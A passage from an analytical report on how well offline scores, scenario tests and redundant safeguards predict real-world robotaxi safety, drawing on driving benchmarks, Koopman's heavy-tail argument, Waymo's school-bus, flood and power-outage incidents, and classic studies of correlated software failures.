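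However, Gamerdinger and colleagues used statistical imitations of sensors instead of real detectors, and did not use the results to drive a car. They showed that EPSM responds to dangerous misses as intended, but did not test whether cars crash less often when their detectors have better EPSM scores.

### High scores that still lead to a crash

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for perception errors that would barely lower a detector's score but still cause a crash. They tested two planners in five scenarios in CARLA, such as turning left across traffic. Their search program first hid one vehicle at a time to find which ones the planner would hit if they went undetected. It then looked for the shortest gap in detection that still caused a collision. Finally, it restored detections at random, added small errors in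 position and orientation, and kept each change that raised the perception score without preventing the crash.

In the left turn, the planner crashed after one missed detection out of 390 and an average position error of six centimetres. The NDS for that drive was 0.98. Most of the errors the search found scored higher than 99% of BEVFusion's real results on a set of nuScenes scenes. The search still found crashes with few missed detections under a version of NDS that penalises long gaps in detection, sometimes by gradually shifting a vehicle's reported position until the tracking software followed the wrong path.

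A crash was much harder to cause in the scenario where the car was following another vehicle. The search had to hide that vehicle in nearly a third of its detections, which lowered the NDS to 0.81. Across the scenarios, small random changes to the errors often prevented the crashes. The experiment therefore proves that a high detection score cannot guarantee safe driving, but not that such crashes are common. Sadeghi and colleagues say they could not determine whether the total probability of these errors is above or below a given safety limit.

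### Simulating a detector's mistakes

Developers can estimate how often perception errors cause crashes by using a perception error model, a statistical model that imitates a detector's mistakes. They run the real detector on labelled recordings and match its output to the true objects. They then fit the model to predict how likely the detector is to find an object, and how large its errors will be, given factors such as the object's distance and how much of it is hidden. In simulation, the model takes the list of true objects, removes or shifts some of them, and passes the result to the planner. The simulator doesn't have to produce realistic images or run the detector, so developers can simulate many more trials.

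Sadeghi and colleagues fitted such a model to BEVFusion using nuScenes recordings, and it reproduced the detector's average errors reasonably well on scenes they had set aside. They then adjusted the driving system until it had no collisions in 100 random trials of each scenario. The search described above still found crashes in the adjusted system, using errors that were fairly likely under the model.

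The two results are compatible. One hundred trials without a crash show only that the crash rate is probably below 3% per trial, by the formula used earlier for miles without a death. Even that figure is too favourable, because the team used the same trials to choose the system's settings. Developers can estimate lower rates with more trials or with importance sampling, but those estimates still depend on the error model being right.

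An error model can have flaws that don't show up in averages. If it draws each frame's errors independently, it will almost never produce long gaps in detection. If it leaves out something that affects detection, such as dark clothing, no simulated pedestrian will be as hard to detect as some real ones. Sadeghi and colleagues' model predicts missed cars and position errors but not detections of objects that aren't there, so it can't reveal the unnecessary braking they cause. A model fitted to one version of a detector may also be wrong for the next.

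Error models and detection scores require a readable list of objects, so developers of end-to-end systems rely more on scores for the planned path.

### Path error, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

The simplest planning score is path error, the average distance from the human driver's path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (May 2026) found it a poor guide after collecting published results for driving models that researchers had tested both open-loop and closed-loop. For seven models, the study reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and closed-loop driving score, but the values in its table give −0.14. Rank correlation is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both scores, −1 if the orders are opposite and around 0 if they are unrelated. A negative correlation is expected, since a smaller error should mean better driving, but with seven models neither figure is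 distinguishable from zero.

Path error may still identify very bad models. In *DriveE2E*, a simulated test based on real junctions, a model that plans only from the car's own past movement had an average path error of 8.36 metres and succeeded on 1% of its drives. The same type of model had done well on nuScenes, where most of the driving is simpler. Among the better models, VAD had the smallest path error, at 0.89 metres, and succeeded on 35% of its drives, but UniAD succeeded on 47% with an error of 1.08 metres.

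NAVSIM is an open-loop benchmark that replaces path error with a set of safety and progress scores. It takes the path a model plans for the next four seconds and checks it against recorded traffic, which doesn't react. For each scene, the total is

NAVSIM score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC falls to zero if the car is clearly at fault in a collision, and DAC falls to zero if it leaves the drivable area. TTC measures time to collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route.

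Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA, where other traffic reacts to the car. Each route's score is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The driving score is the average over all routes. The 2026 study found eight models with complete results on both benchmarks:

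| Model | No collision (NC) | Drivable area (DAC) | Time to collision (TTC) | Progress (EP) | NAVSIM total | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 91.9 | 92.9 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 96.0 | 94.6 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 96.8 | 94.9 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.6 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
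| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |

NAVSIM's total score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score, far stronger than path error's. The progress score alone reached 0.83 and the collision score alone only 0.45. Multiplying just the collision, drivable-area and progress scores also gave 0.90, because comfort scores were almost perfect for every model and time-to-collision scores varied little.

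NAVSIM and Bench2Drive rank a few systems differently. DriveSuprim leads on NAVSIM but comes second to SparseDriveV2 on Bench2Drive. SafeDrive falls from third on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive, which the study attributes to its caution. NAVSIM rewards a car for avoiding other vehicles, while on Bench2Drive a slow car can miss a green light, fall behind schedule and run out of time.

The study's data don't fit this explanation well. SafeDrive beat both Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 on all four of the NAVSIM measures in the table, including progress, yet had a lower driving score than either. No weighting of these measures could rank it below them. The study also reports that the version of the driving score it used for these eight models counts slow driving separately. The drop probably came from something NAVSIM doesn't measure, such as how well the model recovers from its own mistakes or handles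 CARLA's images.

With only eight models, these correlations are very uncertain. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.53 to 0.98 for the NAVSIM total, 0.30 to 0.97 for progress and −0.37 to 0.88 for the collision score. These results don't show that the progress score predicts driving better than the collision score does. Leaving out SafeDrive alone would raise the collision score's correlation from 0.45 to about 0.67. The collision scores also differ by less than two points, which makes any correlation hard to detect. Repeated runs of the same model on Bench2Drive can differ by about five points, more than the gap between some neighbouring models in the table.

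Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found in simulation that offline errors predicted driving performance even less well than earlier studies had reported. A score based on the model's uncertainty improved the correlation with driving performance by over 13%. Guan and colleagues point out that open-loop tests often penalize a sensible path because the human driver chose a different one, for example by passing a cyclist earlier. They advise researchers to support any claim about driving with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic.

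Scores may be more useful for comparing versions of one model. Waymo work cited in the 2026 study found that, within one family of models, as more data and computing power reduced open-loop error, closed-loop failures also fell predictably. This pattern did not hold across different designs. It may not hold for every kind of update either, since the *ContinualDrive* experiments found that closed-loop driving got worse after retraining even when open-loop error fell.

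### Why a driving score is not a crash rate

Even a perfect correlation with Bench2Drive's driving score would not show that an offline score predicts safety. Suppose one car completes every route but hits a pedestrian on 10% of them. Its driving score is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50, or 95. A second car never hits anything but gets stuck halfway along 20% of its routes, so its score is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50, or 90, which is lower even though the car is safer. Completing more of a route directly raises the driving score, which may be part of why progress correlates so well with it.

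The routes also don't represent ordinary traffic. Each one contains a difficult situation that the benchmark's designers chose, and the score doesn't account for how often such situations occur on real roads. There are also far too few routes to measure a realistic crash rate. A car that completed all 220 without a collision could still have a true rate of more than one collision per 100 routes. By comparison, human drivers in Waymo's cities have about one injury crash every 265,000 miles.

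The models in these comparisons are far below that standard. The best of the eight completed only 70% of its routes without an infraction. A score that distinguishes models failing on 30% of routes from models failing on 80% may not distinguish between two cars that are both good enough to carry passengers.

### What would settle the question

A better experiment would change one component at a time and keep the rest of the car the same. Researchers could record the offline scores of many detectors, connect each one to the same planner and measure collisions in closed-loop simulation, with dangerous situations weighted by how often they occur on real roads. Repeating this with a second planner would show whether the ranking of the detectors depends on the planner. Researchers would need nearly 40 detectors to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.45 between offline scores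 and collisions.

Only companies with large fleets can compare offline scores with real crashes. For each software release, a company could publish the scores it recorded beforehand and the injury crash rate that followed. Even Waymo would expect only about ten injury crashes in four weeks, so in that time it would probably miss a 20% increase in the rate, though it would have a good chance of detecting a doubling. A company would therefore need to combine results from many releases to learn whether small differences in offline scores predict differences in crash rates.

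## Does tested performance carry over to rare events, new places and new software?

At best, a test score predicts how a system will drive only in situations like those in the test. A learned component has had no direct practice with situations its developers never recorded. As a dataset grows and developers fix the failures it reveals, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from situations missing from the dataset. Engineers disagree about how large this risk is and how quickly it shrinks.

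### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Koopman argues that driving has a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of the danger comes from a huge number of situations that are each extremely rare. Two imaginary cars show why this matters. Both meet surprises, which are dangerous situations that their developers did not foresee. Car A has 100 types of surprise, each occurring once in a million miles. Car B has 100,000 types, each occurring once in a billion miles. Both cars meet 100 surprises per million miles, so their driving records look the same at first.

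Now suppose the developers fix each type perfectly the first time they see it. If a type turns up at a rate of r per mile, the chance that nobody has seen it after N miles is e^(−rN). With n types, the rate of surprises that remains is

remaining rate = n × r × e^(−rN)

| Miles driven | Car A, surprises per million miles | Car B, surprises per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 million | 37 | 99.9 |
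| 10 million | 0.005 | 99 |
| 100 million | practically 0 | 90 |
| 1 billion | practically 0 | 37 |

After 10 million miles, Car B's developers have fixed about 995 types of surprise, roughly ten times as many as Car A's developers, but have lowered their car's rate of surprises by only 1%. In a workshop talk, Koopman (2018) described a version of Car B with even rarer surprises, where a billion miles of testing and fixing raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

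*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a heavy tail of rare events could make it impossible to achieve safety just by test-driving vehicles and fixing each failure. A later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. A sample of lottery results used to train a model would probably contain no jackpots, although they are in some sense the most important results.

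### Whether one lesson covers many cases

The calculation assumes that each fix repairs only one type of surprise, but supporters of large learned models expect much more from training. If Car B could learn to handle 99 related types from an example of one surprise, it would in effect have 1,000 groups of surprises, each occurring once in 10 million miles. The first 10 million miles would then cut its rate by 63% instead of 1%. Elluswamy claims that one large model can learn the rare cases together, and Kendall claims that it can generalise to unfamiliar ones. Both claims depend on such groups being large.

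The optimists' best published evidence comes from the Waymo scaling study mentioned earlier, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). The link it found between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of models is a power law, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* If error follows a power law in the amount of data D, then

error = k × D^(−α)

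where k and α are constants, and halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data. The cost of progress therefore depends heavily on α. With an α of 0.5, halving the error takes four times the data. It takes 16 times the data if α is 0.25, and about 1,000 times if α is 0.1. These values are only illustrations, but Waymo's mileage gives a sense of scale. At the fleet's pace in early 2026, collecting four times its 271.3 million driverless miles would take about four more years, and collecting 16 times as many would take about 20. A larger fleet would shorten both periods, and simulation can supply some of the data.

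A power law makes progress predictable for developers, but it doesn't show that a model generalises to unseen events. A heavy tail of rare event types can produce the same curve without any generalisation. Suppose there are about 3.2 (√10) times as many types of surprise at each tenfold increase in rarity, and each fix repairs only one type. The rate of unseen surprises is then inversely proportional to the square root of the miles driven, which is a power law with an α of 0.5. Average error is also a poor measure of the worst events, because something that happens once in 100 million miles has almost no effect on an average.

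### New cities and new weather

In a new city, a learned component may encounter familiar situations more or less often. Developers can correct for this by reweighting old test results if they have measured the failure rate in each situation. The city may also contain things that were missing from the training data, and reweighting can't provide a failure rate for those. Sometimes the scene looks familiar but the correct action is different. For example, drivers are usually allowed to turn right at a red light in Los Angeles but not in New York City. A runtime monitor that flags unusual images would not detect this change, because the images look normal.

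The *Cam2Sim* experiment and Miao and colleagues' simulations in fog and rain showed that distribution shift can make research models fail. Commercial systems have much more training data, so these results don't show how often such shifts cause failures in robotaxis.

Public evidence on new cities is limited. Waymo's pooled record across five metropolitan areas is strong, which would be unlikely if its software worked only in the first. But in a small sample from Austin, IIHS found a crash rate slightly above the rate for human drivers, and Wayve's early demonstration in Tokyo did not measure a crash rate. New kinds of road can also expose new faults. Waymo recalled its software over freeway construction zones in July 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It issued another recall over closed freeway lanes in November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo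 Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### School buses and the 2025 update

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that broke this rule in some situations, and had installed it widely by mid-September. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that the release changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. An older feature, which had not caused this problem before, made the cars avoid blocking priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. With the new predictions, the software in a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

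The first event Waymo traced to this fault happened on 22 September. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car on a side street stopped at a school bus, then drove around its front, near children who were getting off, and continued past its other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. In its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

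Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while analysing a rise in such events. Waymo validated a fix and installed it between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule. The fix stopped the software from prioritising clearing the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo's December recall report covered 3,067 vehicles. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from before the fix was complete, and recorded no collisions.

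Austin's school district counted more violations than that. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about a letter that listed 19 of them and included a request to stop driving at certain times. She asked whether the company would do so. Waymo refused to suspend service and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

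The violations continued, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

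Unlike in the failure described in the recall report, the car waited until a person gave it the wrong answer. By mid-January, the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman accused Waymo of choosing to keep children in avoidable danger after at least two failed fixes. Waymo said it had seen "material improvement" since the update and had been collecting data with the district on the buses' light patterns.

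On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed their school bus safety violations. NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

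The fix did not end the violations, but it may have made them rarer. Waymo's cars drove perhaps 20 million miles between mid-September and 17 November 2025, and roughly 110 million from then until the end of June 2026. At a constant rate per mile, about 85% of the violations over the whole period would have come after the fix. A share of 55% would mean the rate had fallen by more than three quarters, while 95% would mean it had more than tripled. "Most" could describe either share, so it doesn't show whether the rate fell or rose. School holidays and greater public attention would also affect the figures, and NHTSA may have counted over a different period.

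The official documents establish that a change in prediction, combined with an older feature, exposed a fault. They do not state whether Waymo retrained a model or changed the conventional code around it. Waymo uses learned software for prediction, so retraining is a plausible inference. The question the car sent in January suggests that its software had low confidence in its reading of the bus's signals, and Waymo's work on light patterns is consistent with this. NTSB has not determined the cause, and NHTSA is still examining why the later incidents happened.

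The concentration of reports in Austin doesn't prove that the software transferred badly to that city. The bus in the January incident had stop-arm cameras, which record passing vehicles, and a district with such cameras will document violations that a district without them would miss.

### The 2026 flood recall

The flood recall involved a fault that had been in the software for years. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The water swept it into a creek (Claims Journal, 2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022.

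By the time of the incident, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. San Antonio was not one of the five metropolitan areas in its published crash comparison, so even a perfect record in those areas would not have tested the cars on San Antonio's roads. This is the kind of gap Koopman warns about, although flooding was a foreseeable hazard, since Waymo's simulation demonstrations in February had included a flooded cul-de-sac.

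The recall report also shows that the car detected the water but responded wrongly, so training the detector on more pictures of floods would probably not have been enough. Waymo has not published whether a learned planner, a written rule or both produced the decision to continue.

Waymo first restricted the operational design domain. On the day of the incident, it began using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely, while it developed a permanent fix. This approach depends on predicting where the water will be rather than on how the car responds to it. On 20 May, another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. According to EVwire, Waymo said the water had risen faster than the National Weather Service's alerts.

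TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that Waymo had stopped service in five cities by the next day. The problem returned in San Francisco on 18 November, when a storm flooded streets and disabled at least one car. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* notes that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service.

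### Checking a new version against the old one

Developers check new software for regressions, or the loss of behaviour that used to be correct, by running the old and new versions through every scenario in a library of driving scenarios in closed-loop simulation. Each scenario has a condition for passing, such as staying stopped until a school bus withdraws its stop arm. Engineers review the scenarios that only the old version passed and decide whether each new failure is serious. If the release goes ahead, the company can install it on a few cars at a time and watch for problems, as Waymo did with its school-bus fix.

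Comparing the versions scenario by scenario can reveal new faults that the total hides. The two image classifiers, for example, had equal scores but made different errors. An update that fixes awkward parking but introduces failures involving children near buses has probably made the car more dangerous, even if the car passes more scenarios overall.

A release that shows no new failures on the scenario library can still contain a regression. By the rule used earlier for miles without a death, 10,000 passes give 95% confidence that the update breaks fewer than three in 10,000 similar situations. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each meeting 100 such situations a day, could still have up to 90 new failures a day. This figure assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of what the cars will meet. A real library consists largely of situations engineers already know about, many of them past failures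 that developers have since used for training. For Car B in the heavy-tail example, a library built from every surprise in 10 million miles would contain only 1% of the types of surprise.

Repeated use also makes the library of test scenarios less informative. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes the same scenarios, they may fit it to those scenarios without improving it elsewhere. They can reduce this risk by hiding some scenarios from the training team and replacing them once the team has seen the results.

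The school-bus fault shows how a test can miss a regression even when it covers the right situation. The cars slowed or stopped for the bus and committed the violation afterwards. Both versions would have passed a scenario that ended once the car had stopped. To find the fault, testers needed a longer scenario in which the new predictions also triggered the old feature for clearing the way. Waymo has not published which tests it ran before the August release. Testing every such interaction is difficult because a system with 50 separate behaviours has 1,225 pairs, and each pair could interact differently on different roads.

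### Evidence that would settle the question

The school bus data don't include the number of stopped buses that the cars met. Waymo could publish encounters and violations for each software version and city, including violations that nobody reported to the police. If a version met 3,000 stopped buses and passed none illegally, Waymo could say with 95% confidence that its violation rate was below one in 1,000. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 encounters without a violation. A company would need far fewer encounters than the miles it would need to compare crash rates between versions, so it could check a specific fix fairly quickly.

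An experiment could also test the main disagreement between Koopman and the optimists. Researchers would remove one kind of event, such as flooded roads, from all the training data, including the simulated data, then train models on increasing amounts of the remaining data and test them on the missing event. If failures on floods fell almost as fast as failures in general, the model would be learning something that carries over to unseen hazards. If failures on floods stayed level while the average improved, more data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Researchers would have to repeat this with many kinds of event, because a model might generalise well to unusual vehicles and badly to water. They could test new places the same way, by leaving one city out of the training data and then driving there.

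Companies could also use a standard statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate, to estimate how often their cars will meet types of surprise they haven't yet seen. The rate is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the miles driven. After 10 million miles, Car B's developers would have seen about 990 types once, which correctly suggests a rate of 99 surprises of unseen types per million miles. Car A's developers would have seen almost every type several times. The estimate depends on how engineers sort surprises into types, so an outside body would need to fix the categories in advance. It also doesn't measure how severe the surprises are.

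A company could publish its predicted rates of injury crashes, traffic violations and new kinds of unexpected event before opening in a new city, then report the actual rates for the same software after opening. A series of accurate predictions across different climates and road systems would be strong evidence that its test results carry over. It would be weaker evidence about events too rare to appear in the first months of service, such as a flood on a fast road.

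## Do the driving model and its checks fail together?

No test library covers every hazard, so developers add safeguards that should catch the driving model's mistakes in unfamiliar situations. In a layered safety argument, they multiply the model's error rate by the rate at which the check misses those errors. If the model makes a dangerous error in one situation in 1,000, and the check misses one error in 1,000, the car should do something dangerous only once in a million situations. This calculation is valid only if the check works as well in the situations where the model fails as it does everywhere else. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason.

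### Why failures coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied this problem for NASA. They imagined many teams separately writing programs to the same specification. Some inputs are harder than others, and θ(x) is the share of teams whose program would get input x wrong. The chance p that a randomly chosen program fails is the average of θ(x) over the inputs it meets in use. On any one input, two randomly chosen programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs,

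P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = p² + variance of θ(x)

Multiplying the two programs' failure probabilities gives p², which leaves out the variance in difficulty across inputs. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in any other case the probability that both programs fail together is higher than p².

Suppose a driving system's two channels fail only in the same hard 1% of situations, and each fails in 10% of those. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 situations. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million situations, but here they fail together once in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1²). The rate is higher because when one channel fails, the car is in a hard situation, where the other channel has a 10% chance of failing too.

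A majority vote among three such channels would still fail about 2.8 times in 10,000. If each channel failed in 60% of the hard situations, the vote would fail in 65% of them, which is worse than a single channel.

Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over randomly chosen programs, and engineers can do better by choosing channels with different weaknesses. If a camera fails only in low sun and a radar only near metal barriers, they may never fail together. But in the example, the two channels reach one joint failure in a million only if at most 1% of the situations that are hard for one are also hard for the other.

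### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately, and every program passed 200 random tests before the experiment.

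The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one California program failed all of the same tests. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Many other pairs never failed together.

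About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others checked only one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson blamed these mistakes on gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics and found no fault in the specification.

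In their counts, an average program failed 702 times in the million tests, while a randomly chosen pair failed together about 13 times. Adding a second program therefore made failure about 54 times rarer. This is a large benefit, but multiplying the failure rates would have predicted an improvement of about 1,900 times.

Students wrote these short programs for a single task, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs. They also said it did not mean that using several versions never works. Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately.

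Testing can increase the overlap between two channels' failures. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. If a car developer runs two channels through the same scenario library and fixes every failure, the remaining failures in both will mostly be in situations the library lacks.

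### Separate cameras and lidar

Mobileye relies heavily on separate sensing channels. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Each builds its own model of the surroundings, and Mobileye ran separate test fleets to check that each could drive alone. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compared the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. Mobileye says it can validate each channel with tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions.

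Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in 100 million hours. That rate requires the radar and lidar channel to fail in only one of every 10,000 cases where the camera channel fails. A test of 30,000 hours would include only about three camera failures, far too few to show this.

Testing the channels together would take about 300 million hours without a joint failure, the same as testing a car with a single channel. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high.

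Mobileye accepts that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but expects the two sensors to make different errors. A camera might miss an object, while lidar might mistake particles in the air for one. An article on MacSurfer quotes this argument and agrees that different sensors provide useful redundancy, but calls it "a much bigger leap" to treat their failures as uncorrelated. Radar supports Mobileye's case, since it works in fog and rain that impair cameras and lidar.

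The channels can share other weaknesses, though. If the labelling instructions for the training data leave out people sitting on the kerb, both channels may learn to ignore such people, whichever sensors they use. Mobileye also applies its RSS safety rules to both channels. If those rules wrongly assume that nobody will run out from behind a parked car, the car can drive too fast even when both channels model its surroundings correctly.

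When one learned component combines data from several sensors, as in Waymo's cars, Mobileye calls the sensors complementary rather than redundant. Combining the data lets the software use weak evidence from several sensors that might not count as a detection in any one of them. But an error in that component can affect everything that depends on it.

### Checks trained on the same data

Two networks trained on the same data can share most of their errors. The two image classifiers described earlier, which Yan, Xiong and colleagues trained from different random starting values, were each wrong on 21.7% of the test images. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 4.7% of the images. But they gave different answers on only 10.4%, so both must have been wrong on at least 16.5%, which is at least three quarters of each classifier's errors.

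Some of those images were probably ambiguous or mislabelled, and a monitor has a different task from the model it checks, so this figure doesn't apply directly to cars. But it suggests that changing only the random starting values creates little independence between networks, which is a problem for monitors that rely on disagreement between them.

Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and a monitor trained on the same recordings catches 99% of the detector's errors in tests. The developers would expect one pedestrian in 100,000 to be missed by both. But if half of the detector's misses on the road involve wheelchair users, who were absent from the recordings, and the monitor never catches those misses, both systems miss about one pedestrian in 2,000. The monitor then catches only about half of the detector's errors.

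Tests before release can have the same weakness, since Waymo adapts its Driver, Simulator and Critic from one underlying model. If that model treated deep water as a wet road, the Driver might enter a flood, the Simulator might generate harmless floods, and the Critic might approve the driving. The Critic can still recognise some errors that the Driver had too little information to avoid, because it examines recordings of completed drives. For example, a pedestrian who was barely visible at 40 metres may be obvious a second later. The Critic is less likely to catch an error that occurs because it and the Driver both misinterpret the scene in the same way.

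A check with no learned parts shares no training data with the driving model. The lidar detector in *Perception Simplex* measures slopes between laser returns, so mistakes in labelled training data can't affect it. It can still fail together with the driving model if both rely on the same lidar and it gets dirty. Waymo says its validation layer enforces "hard physics-based constraints", but the layer can apply them only to hazards it has information about, and that information may come from the main model.

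### The San Francisco power cut

A shared cause can also disable many cars at once. On 20 December 2025, Waymo had 829 cars in the part of San Francisco affected by a power cut, and many of them stopped in the same few hours. If each of the 829 cars independently had a 0.1% chance of being stuck at a given moment, the chance of ten or more being stuck together would be about one in 50 million.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes they also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for an answer. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says that requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m. and the assistants took longer to answer. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited, and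 Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., the cars in the affected area recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo says some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. City dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The power cut had therefore created a need for help while Waymo's means of providing it were overloaded. SFMTA cautions that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the outage.

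A remote support team can be large enough for ordinary days but too small for an emergency. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars in March 2026. Suppose all 70 are on duty and can together answer 140 requests a minute, or two each. If each car normally asks for help once an hour, the fleet sends 50 requests a minute and no car waits long. Now suppose a power cut leaves 800 cars each needing an answer after every four minutes of driving. While also serving the other 2,200 cars, the operators can give those 800 only about 103 answers a minute, so each gets one about every eight minutes and spends nearly half its time waiting.

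Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. But a request for confirmation protects people only if someone answers it, so a safety argument must also cover the staff and communications. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also disrupted mobile networks and that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block emergency services after an earthquake. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the remote staff treat each car separately.

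Waymo has since added alerts for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as having no power. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo director says that cars with this information do not need to contact a remote assistant at dark signals. This should prevent a similar backlog, but it removes a human check, and an incorrect message could affect every car in the area. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Waymo cars were involved in more gridlock during the city's Fourth of July celebrations, and the mayor then asked for statewide standards.

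Human review can also fail for the same reason as the software. Cars tend to send remote assistants scenes that are hard to interpret, and a person looking at the same images may find them hard too. This may be what happened in Austin in January 2026, when a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

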